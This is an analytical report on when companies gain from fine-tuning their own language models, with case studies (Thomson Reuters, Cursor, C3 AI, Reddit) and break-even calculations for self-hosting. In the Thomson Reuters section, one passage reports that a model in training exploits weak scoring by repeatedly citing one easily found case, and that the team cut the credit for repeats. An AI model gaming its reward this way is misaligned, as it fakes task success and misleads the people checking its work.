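If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the first has an advantage of about −1.4, the middle two have zero, and the last has about +1.4. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that task. The team ran into this problem when the Nvidia software they were using put each attempt at a task in its own group, with no others to compare it to, because the attempts had involved different searches.

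The practice environment should resemble the product, because the model learns to use the tools and documents it practises with. Thomson practised legal research with the company's own search tools and databases. It had an hour to plan its research, find sources and write a report with citations.

Simple programs checked whether the cited cases existed. Other language models, running on 32 dedicated chips, judged whether the sources supported the claims. A model in training will exploit weaknesses in its scoring, for example by repeatedly citing one easily found case, so the team reduced the credit for repeated citations.

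During the small model's first round of reinforcement learning, the share of claims that its cited sources directly supported rose from 47% to 65%. The share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The share that contradicted their sources hardly changed, so the training did more to help the model find support than to remove its errors.

Unlike the product, the training environment used a single agent to do everything. The company's full research system has one agent plan the work, several do the research and another write the report, which makes it hard to tell which agent's work made a report good. The training still helped when the team put the model into the full system. Its average score for factual support rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and completeness rose from 0.71 to 0.79, though its reports became slightly less concise.

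### Testing and deployment

A company needs tests before it starts training, to choose a starting model and to notice any damage during training. Experts at Thomson Reuters wrote more than 11,000 questions and tasks for 20 internal tests. The team also ran a small sample of public tests after each stage of training to compare the new version with the original, and ran a broader set at the end.

Experts can't read every answer, so language models do much of the scoring, and their scores need checking too. When a model gave each legal answer a single overall score, the correlation with four legal experts' scores was only 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the model separately checked how many of the answer's claims were correct and how many of the required points the answer covered.

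In the final tests, Thomson averaged 78.5% overall, compared with 73.0% for Qwen. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but their results also show factuality falling from 76.2% to 73.7% and robustness from 66.7% to 60.3%. The robustness score measures whether a model notices missing facts and refuses to rely on an overruled case when a user urges it to, both important skills for a legal assistant.

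Thomson Reuters first used the model to review large sets of documents in CoCounsel, its AI product for lawyers. Thomson Reuters says the feature can put up to 100 questions to 10,000 documents at once. A single job could therefore produce a million answers, so a small saving on each one adds up. Customers' administrators can switch the feature to another model.

Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle much of the rest, along with some smaller models. Hron expects Thomson's share to grow, but the labs still earn standard enterprise revenue from the company even though it has built its own model.

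### Why a $450,000 run needed a $40 million project

The $450,000 covers only the computing for the last successful run of the large model, which took about three weeks.

| Stage of the final run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 |
| Preference training | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the models that scored it | 50,500 |
| Total | 87,800 |

These figures, calculated from Chen and colleagues' chip counts and running times, imply a price of about $5 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning took more than half of the time.

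Most of the $40 million went on research, infrastructure and experiments. Chen and colleagues do not break it down further, but a rough calculation shows how it could add up. The core team had about 30 scientists and engineers. If each cost $400,000 a year, two years of their work would cost $24 million. The team had up to 368 chips available, and renting that many for three months at $5 an hour each would cost about $4 million. Before the final run, the team needed computing power to test learning rates, merges and data mixtures.

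Moving data could also have been expensive, because the company stored its data with one cloud provider and rented chips from others, and cloud providers charge for data that leaves their systems. The team built a local store so that it had to transfer each file only once. It estimates that this avoided more than $1.4 million in fees in about six months, or three times the cost of the final run.

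Another company would need to spend more than $40 million to repeat the project from scratch, because Thomson Reuters already had its archive, its search tools and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. It had also bought Safe Sign Technologies, the start-up that supplied part of the team, in 2024, and Chen and colleagues do not list the purchase price among the costs.

However, the company can reuse much of this work when a better starting model appears. It has changed Thomson's starting model close to half a dozen times. Once Qwen 3.5 was available, the team took three months to get from its first experiments to the finished models, and it expects later versions to take less time. The team can keep its cleaned data, tests and practice environments, but it has to train the weights again and may have to search again for the best learning rate and data mixture. C3 AI, which sells business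 software, has been through five generations of its own model in this way.

### Cursor and Reddit

Cursor followed a similar path for its coding model, Composer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, describes how the team continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close copy of the Cursor product. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that models that were better at predicting code after the first phase also did better after the second. Cursor has an advantage over a legal publisher here because it can often check a program by running it, while a legal answer usually needs an expert's marking scheme.

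Cursor built much of its own training system, but Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, which hosted the reinforcement learning and ran the model under a commercial partnership. Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, which came third in an independent ranking of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Like Thomson Reuters, Cursor still offers other companies' models alongside its own.

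Reddit left more of the work to a supplier. It used Nova Forge, an Amazon service that cost $100,000 a year at launch, to train a model that helps moderate posts. Amazon provides partly trained versions of its Nova models and runs the training system, while the customer provides its data and knowledge of the task. Reddit reports that the model misses fewer threats and does work that Reddit used to divide among several models. This approach requires a much smaller engineering team, but Nova is a closed model, so Reddit can't move its version to another supplier.

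## When does a fine-tuned model beat a general frontier model?

A fine-tuned model, even a small one, often beats a frontier model at sorting documents into fixed categories and at writing code in a language missing from public data. In specialist subjects such as medicine, general models have mostly kept up. The few direct comparisons on long tasks that use tools come mainly from companies that sell customised models. A fair test gives the general model clear instructions, worked examples and the relevant documents, because a company can supply these without training a model.

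### BloombergGPT

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on financial and general text. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tested two of OpenAI's general models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on financial tasks. Their paper, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), compared the two with small models tuned for each task and with BloombergGPT, using Bloomberg's published scores. GPT-4 had no retrieval, but its prompts included up to 20 worked examples.

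Most of the results below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model applies a label wrongly or omits one that belongs. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts towards a given subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
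| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial tables | 76 | 43 | 61 |

Within months of BloombergGPT's release, GPT-4, which had not been trained specifically for finance, outperformed it on every task here except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this.

The small models led GPT-4 by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names, and were also better at identifying how the people and companies in a filing were related. But they depended heavily on the right training data. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements and only 17 after training on general text. GPT-4 won most clearly on questions that needed several steps of arithmetic. On one set of these questions, it scored 78% when told to reason step by step, compared with 69% for the tuned model and 91% for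 human experts.

### Sorting and labelling

Small tuned models still win some of these comparisons against more recent frontier models. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Yousefiramandi and Cooney of Clarivate, which sells patent information, used LoRA to tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to sort patents. They compared it with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on two sets of patents, one with five categories and one with 14. The general models had no retrieval and received the same instructions in three versions: alone, with five worked examples, and with a request to reason first. Opus 4.6 with five examples was the best of them, scoring 82.3 on the first set and 75.2 on the second. The tuned Llama scored 86.0 and 78.5, while a chat-trained version of the same Llama without this tuning scored 21 and 17.

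The tuned model's lead on the first set is about 15 patents out of 400, and its results varied a lot between training runs. On the second set, three of the four runs failed, though a later run with the same settings scored 85.8. Clarivate also got good results from ModernBERT, a much smaller model that processes text but doesn't generate it. After tuning, it scored 85.2 and 80.6 and sorted about 90 patents a second, compared with about two for the Llama. A company can train either model on one inexpensive chip, so a frontier lab is unlikely to earn much from this kind of work even when fine-tuning gives better results.

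Fine-tuned models seem to have a larger advantage when output rules are strict. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. On real documents the lead fell to 7.4 points. The general models had only a prompt, and GPT-5 sometimes invented category names. Developers can usually prevent this without training the model, by using software that restricts its output to an approved list, so the 15-to-20-point lead probably overstates what fine-tuning adds.

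A tuned model can also score well by learning a quirk of its training data. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared ways of telling posts in a Reddit forum about anxiety from posts in forums about depression, bipolar disorder and suicide. A frontier model with no examples in its prompt scored 84.6, and a small tuned model scored 83.1. But 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. When the researchers deleted the names of the conditions, a 3-billion-weight model tuned with LoRA lost 25.4 points, the most of any model tested, and a frontier model lost 8.6, the least. Relying on those names is a serious weakness because such a tool is most useful for finding people who haven't yet named their condition. A company could easily miss a weakness like this if it tests its tuned model only on data from the same source as its training data.

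Companies can also use the two kinds of model together. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a paper by Walmart researchers, describes using a small tuned model to sort survey responses and passing the uncertain cases to a general one. On about 10,000 responses covering 16 topics, the small model scored 96 and took 12 minutes. GPT-3.5 scored 79, with or without examples, and took about six hours. GPT-3.5 is very old, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence about current models, but the cost of preparing the data is still relevant. The researchers estimated that human labelling for the tuned model cost about $11,000, while running GPT-3.5 cost $44 at most.

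### Private languages and code

A general model can't have learned a programming language that a company keeps private. C3 AI builds its business software with such a language, and *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 97 tasks from the company's own work. In each task, a model had to complete an empty function from a written description, and C3 ran tests on the code.

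C3's own model, Narwhal, passed 74% of the tasks, taking under a second per request. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11% in one to two seconds each when given a single search of C3's documentation, which C3 found made no measurable difference. When they worked as agents, with tools and instructions for using C3's platform, they passed 60% to 61% but took about two minutes per request. Narwhal has 27 billion weights and runs on a single chip. C3 made it from an open-weight model by continued pre-training on C3's own code, followed by reinforcement learning.

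C3 sells the software that Narwhal supports and ends the article with a sales pitch, so there is reason for some caution about these figures. Narwhal beat the agents by only about 13 tasks, and C3 doesn't explain how it kept the test functions out of its training code. A single search is also a weak form of retrieval, as the jump from 11% to 60% shows. The difference in speed is harder to dispute. A programmer waiting for a suggestion needs it within a second or so, though a two-minute delay would hardly matter in an overnight job.

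Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), university researchers in Switzerland and Spain with no model to sell, found a similar pattern. Their paper, *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, used Gleam and MoonBit, two public programming languages so new that the models had seen almost no examples of them. The table gives the percentage of 227 hard tasks that each model solved on its first attempt.

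| Model and method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no help | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval from the documentation | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder base model after continued pre-training | 12.5 | 25.9 |

Continued pre-training helped most, even though the researchers found only 262 MoonBit projects to train on. The advantage of supervised fine-tuning was less certain. On MoonBit, OpenAI's o3-mini with help in its prompt did slightly better than a fine-tuned Qwen 3. Even the best method failed on about three-quarters of the hard MoonBit tasks.

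The general models in this test are now old, and none of them worked as an agent. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures, and up to 90% of o3-mini's, were syntax errors. An agent that could run the code would get the error messages and try again, which may partly explain why agents did so much better than retrieval in C3's test.

Retrieval has particular problems with private code. It usually looks for examples that resemble what the programmer has written so far. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) points out that the closest matches may not include the best solution and may lead the model to use names that don't appear in the programmer's own code. Retrieved examples also do little to teach a model where to stop generating code.

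### Specialist knowledge

Retrieval works much better than further training for questions of fact, because the answer is often in a single passage. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, compared retrieval with continued pre-training on three models of 7 billion weights. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia articles on American news from after the models' original training. One of the models, Mistral 7B, answered 48% correctly on its own, 50% after training on the articles, and 88% with retrieval instead. Training on ten rewordings of each passage as well raised the score without retrieval to 59%. With retrieval added, this version scored 83%, lower than the original model with retrieval.

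The test favoured retrieval somewhat, because GPT-4 wrote each question from one passage and the search only had to find that passage. But retrieval also won on most of the questions taken from an existing exam, which covered anatomy, astronomy and other school and college subjects.

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on short questions and answers, such as who founded a magazine. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts with ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and tested the model on other questions. Its accuracy, in per cent, roughly followed this formula:

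accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model learned to answer correctly during training, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If the model learned every fact in the training set, the formula predicts 44.2% accuracy when all the facts were known and 36.4% when half were unknown.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late in training. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained it only on unknown facts. If they stopped after the five to ten passes that gave the best results, it still correctly answered 96% of the questions that had been easiest for it. After 50 passes, it correctly answered only 56% of them. Stopping early therefore protects existing knowledge, but the model learns few of the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations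 in LLMs* (2025) later offered a possible explanation for the damage. After learning a new fact, models became more likely to give it as an answer in unrelated contexts.

Newer methods of continued pre-training have made it easier to add facts to a model. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports that models learn new information effectively when trained on many different wordings of it. Simple paraphrases that a small Llama model wrote for its own training worked about as well as GPT-4o's.

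Han, Kim and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and the University of Washington used a related method to beat retrieval in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026). They trained small models on a mixture of rewritten documents and generated questions with explained answers. On questions about long stories, an 8-billion-weight Llama trained this way reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with about 65% for the original model with retrieval. An improved version of the method beat retrieval in five of six comparisons across two models and three subjects. Unlike in the Microsoft test, combining training with retrieval worked best, raising accuracy by 9.1% relative to retrieval alone.

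The lead over retrieval is small for the effort. The team generated 700 million tokens of training text for the stories, about 400 times their original length. A company whose documents change every week would have to keep repeating this work, but with retrieval it would only need to add the new files. The team didn't test whether a frontier model with the same documents would have done better than either approach.

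In medicine, where much knowledge is already public, extra training has had mixed results. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that medically tuned models did no better than general ones on questions about HIV care, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in everyday practice. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) calls the record of continued pre-training in specialist fields inconsistent, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites research in which it made a model worse at predicting text from the field it was being trained on. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that it was hard to improve a well-trained model's medical ability without harming its general ability.

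Specialist products can still do well. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated answers from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for doctors, above those from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the study compared whole products, including the sources they search, so we can't tell from it how much any fine-tuning contributed.

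### Long tasks that use tools

Databricks, a data-platform company that sells tools for customising models, used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model, GLM 4.5 Air, as an agent for questions that can take several searches. The agent has to compare what it finds and decide when it has enough to answer. *KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, compares the trained model with Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.2 on six kinds of task, from calculating figures in long financial reports to gathering facts from the company's own meeting notes. All the models used the same search tool.

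The tuned model outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it made three parallel attempts at each question, and it matched Opus 4.6 when it made ten. Databricks reports that it was still cheaper and faster than both. Databricks trained it on only two of the six kinds of task, but it also improved on the other four, so it had learned something more general than the format of one test.

However, Databricks chose the tasks and tools and limited every model to one kind of search. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a frontier model might benefit more from the wider range of tools it would have in a real company. The meeting-notes test, which is closest to ordinary office work, has only 57 questions.

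General models leave room for improvement on such tasks. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to help users by finding and applying information in a collection of documents. It completed 18% to 25% of the tasks, depending on the search method, and 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents from the start. Better retrieval would have fixed only some of the failures. Training on the procedures might help with the rest, but the researchers didn't test a tuned model.

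The evidence from legal work is thinner. Blockchain News reports that researchers used reinforcement learning to train another open-weight model, GLM-5.1, on legal tasks. The share of tasks on which it met every marking criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 13.2%. Some of this gain came from better prompts and tools rather than training.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran a similar legal test on general models. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 14.2% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for Opus 4.8. That 6.7-point gap is the same size as GLM-5.1's gain, although scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable. GLM-5.2, the next open-weight GLM model, tied with Opus 4.8.

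### Whether the gains last

OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because general models had improved. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that its newest models, such as GPT-5.5, followed prompts and kept to a set format much more reliably than earlier ones. OpenAI also said that prompting was now cheaper and faster, and that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. OpenAI benefits if customers believe this, since those who stop tuning may pay for its standard models instead. But the argument is plausible for many early uses of fine-tuning, such as keeping answers in a consistent format.

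A fine-tuned model can lose its lead quickly, as Harvey's first custom model did. In August 2024, *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that Harvey's models significantly outperformed public ones on legal tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 later beat Harvey's model on the same test, according to *Glean for law*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Harvey then moved towards combining several standard models. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 89.22% on the test, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025).

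Huynh and Pham found a similar result with Reddit posts about anxiety. They cite an earlier study of the same data in which fine-tuning raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 74 to 86. They expected a newer frontier model to narrow this gap without closing it, but the untuned frontier model almost matched the earlier tuned score and beat all the tuned models in their own test.

A company can repeat the tuning on a better starting model, as Harvey did with Tenet. C3 has rebuilt Narwhal on five successive starting models, and Delgoshaie and colleagues report that its performance improved each time with no other change to the pre-training recipe. Even after continued pre-training, however, a starting model that scored about 99% on a general test reached only about 75% on C3's own work. Reinforcement learning then raised Narwhal's score on a separate set of questions about the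 platform from 65% to 83% and added 6 to 8 points on the coding test.

An accuracy gain is most likely to last when it depends on knowledge that stays private. A new version of GPT or Claude won't have learned C3's language from the internet, but it may still get better at reading the documentation, using the tools and correcting its own mistakes. A general agent would need only another 14 percentage points to overtake Narwhal on the coding test, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since C3 published its results in April 2026. Repeated tuning gives suppliers recurring work, but the customer has to decide each time whether the new version is worth paying for.

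Few companies are likely to keep this up. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that a small group of companies, such as Cursor, were training models more than ever, while everyone else had turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a standard model. Patience (2026), in *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?*, similarly expects full custom training to suit a narrow group that includes drug researchers, chip designers and defence organisations. Customer service, the most common use of generative AI in a survey by Patience's firm, Futurum, generally doesn't require it.

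A fine-tuned model's advantages in cost and speed may last longer than its advantage in accuracy, because they come mostly from its smaller size. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that on tasks requiring tools, a 3-billion-weight model running on a Mac cost 71 times less than GPT-5 per completed task and took 3.3 seconds rather than 40.8. But it completed only 40% of the tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Smaller models aren't always faster, either. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model that reasoned before answering took more than twice as long as GPT-5 per completed task and was less accurate.

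None of the small models in that test had any extra tuning. As small standard models improve, more of them will become accurate enough for narrow jobs without it. A company deciding whether to keep its tuned model should compare it with both the cheapest standard model that can do the job and the best one available.

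## When is it cheaper to run a model in-house than to pay per token?

Running a model in-house is cheaper than paying per token when a company has enough steady work to keep its chips busy. Few companies have that much work for a large model, but a small specialised model that fits on one or two chips needs far less work to justify running it in-house. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the company can also pay a provider that runs it for many customers, which often costs less than using a frontier lab's best model or running its own machines.

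### What self-hosting involves

Language models run on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100 and newer B200, which a company can buy or rent by the hour. Large models need many at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most stored in 4 bits each, so the weights alone take about 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100s can hold. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

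The company also needs serving software, such as the free programs vLLM and SGLang, to schedule requests and manage the chips' memory. Its staff have to control who can use the model, install security fixes, watch for failures and test each new version. If customers depend on the model, someone has to be on call at night, and the company needs spare chips in case others fail. Providers that charge per token include all of this in the price.

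### Keeping the chips busy

Chips cost the same per hour whether or not they have work to do, so the cost of each token depends on how many the company actually serves:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens served in an hour

Suppose a company rents hardware for $24 an hour that can serve 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour. A million tokens cost $0.67 if the hardware is always busy and $3.33 if it is busy a fifth of the time. The $24 would rent about eight H100s, which went for $2.74 an hour each in actual deals in mid-October and were advertised at a median of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

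A company that uses its model only during a 40-hour working week leaves it idle 76% of the time. Demand also varies within the day, and the company needs enough chips for the busiest moments.

Shared services keep their chips busier partly through batching, or working on many requests at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so with one user, a 70-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight is limited to roughly 48 tokens a second. With 32 users, the chip can read the weights once for all of them and produce about 1,500 tokens a second. Adding users stops raising output when the chip lacks the memory to hold more conversations or the computing power to process them.

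Kimi K3 needs especially large batches. Most of its weights belong to 896 "experts", and the model uses 16 of these for each token. In a batch of 56 tokens, each expert processes an average of one token, so the chips read many weights to produce little output. A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can fill much larger batches than a company with a few dozen.

Pooling demand also reduces the need for spare capacity. Suppose a company needs 100 tokens a second on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and keeps enough capacity for two standard deviations above the average. It needs capacity for 300 tokens a second and uses a third of it on average. Suppose a provider serves 100 such companies whose demand varies independently. Their combined demand averages 10,000 tokens a second, but its standard deviation is only 1,000 because the variations partly cancel out. By the same rule,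 the provider needs capacity for 12,000 tokens a second and uses 83% of it on average.

In practice, demand isn't independent, because many offices are open at the same time. Providers can fill the quiet hours with customers in other time zones and with work that can wait. Doubleword, which specialises in such work, halves its Kimi K3 prices for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also take 50% off for batch work, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Moonshot takes 40% off, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. A company can also keep its own chips busy overnight with batch jobs, but only if it has enough of those jobs.

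### The break-even volume

Suppose a company uses T tokens a year. At a price of p per token, a provider charges it pT. Running the model in-house costs F + cT, where F is the yearly fixed cost and c is the running cost per token, such as electricity. The two are equal when pT = F + cT, so the break-even volume is:

T = F / (p − c)

If c is as high as p, running the model in-house never becomes cheaper. The result must also be within the hardware's capacity, because otherwise the company would need more chips, which would raise F.

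Running Kimi K3 on 64 rented B200s would have a high fixed cost. In early December, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on chip rents, put the price of a B200 at $8.92 an hour, citing the index company Ornn. At that price, 64 cost $5.0 million a year. Five engineers at $400,000 each would bring F to about $7 million. The rent usually covers electricity, so c is close to zero.

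The table shows how many tokens the company would have to use each year before running K3 in-house became cheaper than each alternative. It uses prices from October and November 2026 and assumes three input tokens for every output token, with no discounts.

| Alternative | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Average price | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
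| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $16 | 0.44 trillion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $8 | 0.88 trillion |
| Kimi K3 from a provider | $3 | $15 | $6 | 1.17 trillion |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $4 | 1.75 trillion |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | 35 trillion |

Sol's prices come from OpenAI, and Luna's come from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Using 64 H100s at $2.74 an hour would halve F, and therefore every break-even volume, but these older chips would serve fewer tokens.

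If K3 is good enough for the work, the company could rent it from a provider and cut its average price from $16 to $6 without any hardware of its own. Self-hosting would then have to cost less than $6, which takes more than 1.17 trillion tokens a year. That is 37,000 tokens a second, day and night, or about 155,000 a second if all the work came in a 40-hour week. A seller of private AI systems might cite the 440 billion tokens a year in the first row, but that figure assumes the company would otherwise keep paying $16.

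Renting an open-weight model also reduces dependence on a single supplier. When Moonshot released K3's weights in July, Willison found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. Moonshot plans to stop serving its older K2 models by the end of December, but their weights remain public, so a customer can look for another provider or run them itself. Open-weight models aren't always the cheapest, though, as OpenAI's Sol costs a third less than K3.

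### Customised and small models

A company that customises a model can find it harder to share hardware with other customers, unless it used LoRA and kept its adapter separate. If it changed all the weights, as Thomson Reuters did, nobody else uses the same model, so the company has to pay for chips that serve only its own model, even when a provider runs them.

This matters less for a small model. C3 AI's Narwhal, for example, runs on a single chip. If an H100 is enough for such a model, one plus a spare would cost about $48,000 a year at October's price. A quarter of an engineer's time adds $100,000. With F at $148,000, running the model in-house breaks even with Fable 5.2 at about 9 billion tokens a year and with Sol at 37 billion, or about 1,200 tokens a second on average, which one or two chips can plausibly serve. Breaking even with Luna would take 740 billion tokens, but that comparison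 applies only if Luna is good enough at the job, and it may well not be for work in a private programming language like C3's.

Datadog's forecasting model is even smaller, with at most 2.5 billion weights. Gradient Flow reports that it costs less to run than the statistical system it replaced, once Datadog counts the tuning the old methods needed for every query. This saving is relative to the old system, so it doesn't depend on the price of a chatbot's tokens.

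### Agents

Agents use so many tokens that they can make self-hosting look cheaper. Ivan Lee gave a figure of 3 million tokens per task on The Enterprise AI Show. At that rate, a company would reach 1.17 trillion tokens a year with 390,000 agent tasks, compared with 585 million chatbot questions.

However, most of an agent's tokens are repeats, and providers charge much less for those. Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, explains that an agent sends the whole conversation again at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the total input is:

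k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

Over 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the model receives 5.05 million tokens of input, of which only 100,000 are new. At Fable 5.2's full price, this would cost $40.40. But providers can cache the model's work on the repeated text instead of processing it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, which reduces the session's input cost to $1.79.

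Input for the same session also costs $1.79 with Kimi K3, because its new tokens are cheaper but its cached tokens cost more, at $0.30 per million. K3's output is still much cheaper, and these figures exclude any fee for writing to the cache. Even so, companies that compare only the main input prices will overestimate what they save by leaving a frontier lab.

Caching also raises the break-even volume. Running K3 in-house costs $7 million a year, which would pay for the input of about 3.9 million of these sessions from a provider, or nearly 11,000 a day. A company that hosts the model itself can cache text too, but it has to provide the memory.

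Agents help a company keep its chips busy. An event, such as the arrival of an invoice, can start an agent without an employee opening a chat window, and many of these jobs can wait until night. A company with a large queue of them comes closer to the steady demand that self-hosting requires.

### A published cost study

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long purchased hardware takes to pay for itself. It compares nine open-weight models with five commercial ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus.

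| Open-weight models | Hardware cost | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 24 to 32 billion weights | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Medium, 70 to 120 billion weights | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 |
| Large, 235 billion to 1 trillion weights | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69 |

The shortest break-even times in each group come from comparisons with Opus, which cost almost eight times as much as GPT-5 on the study's mix of tokens. For a company that could have used GPT-5, no medium or large model broke even in under 17 months.

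Most of the assumptions favour self-hosting. The cost model counts only chips and electricity, and the researchers leave staff and maintenance to future work. A tenth of a $400,000 engineer's time would cost $40,000 a year, 20 times the price of the $2,000 chip. The researchers also assume that the chips run at full capacity throughout an eight-hour day. They recommend small models to firms that use under 10 million tokens a month, but EXAONE 4.0 breaks even with GPT-5 in 2.3 months only if it serves 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, it would take more than two years.

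The break-even time also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. The study's formula treats two-thirds of tokens as output, which cost more than input tokens. If three-quarters were input instead, running Kimi K2 in-house would take about 150 months to break even with paying for GPT-5, up from 69.

The study probably makes self-hosting look more expensive than it is by assuming that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, runs a 70-billion-parameter model at only 190 tokens a second. A company with many simultaneous users could probably get far more tokens per second from the chip by batching requests, so its hardware would pay for itself sooner.

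### Falling prices and owned hardware

Pan and colleagues also assume that token prices stay constant, but they are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The decline slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

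This limits how much a company can save by buying hardware. Suppose the hardware saves S dollars a month at today's token prices, and the price of an equivalent service falls steadily by a factor of g each year. If running costs are small, the most the hardware can ever save is:

total saving = 12 × S / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The total equals 4.7 months of savings at today's prices if g is 13, and 7.8 months if g is 4.7. Hardware that would take longer than this to pay for itself at constant prices would never pay for itself. On these assumptions, none of the medium or large models in the study would ever break even with GPT-5.

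The comparison can change quickly when API prices fall. EXAONE scored about 74% on the same science test, close to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna, which costs half as much. If GPT-6 Luna were the alternative and everything else in the study stayed the same, EXAONE's $2,000 chip would take more than five years to pay for itself.

However, a company that owns chips can install better open-weight models on them, so it benefits partly from technical progress. If it has customised its model, it would have to repeat the training on the newer base model. The formula is most relevant to a company that keeps running the same model.

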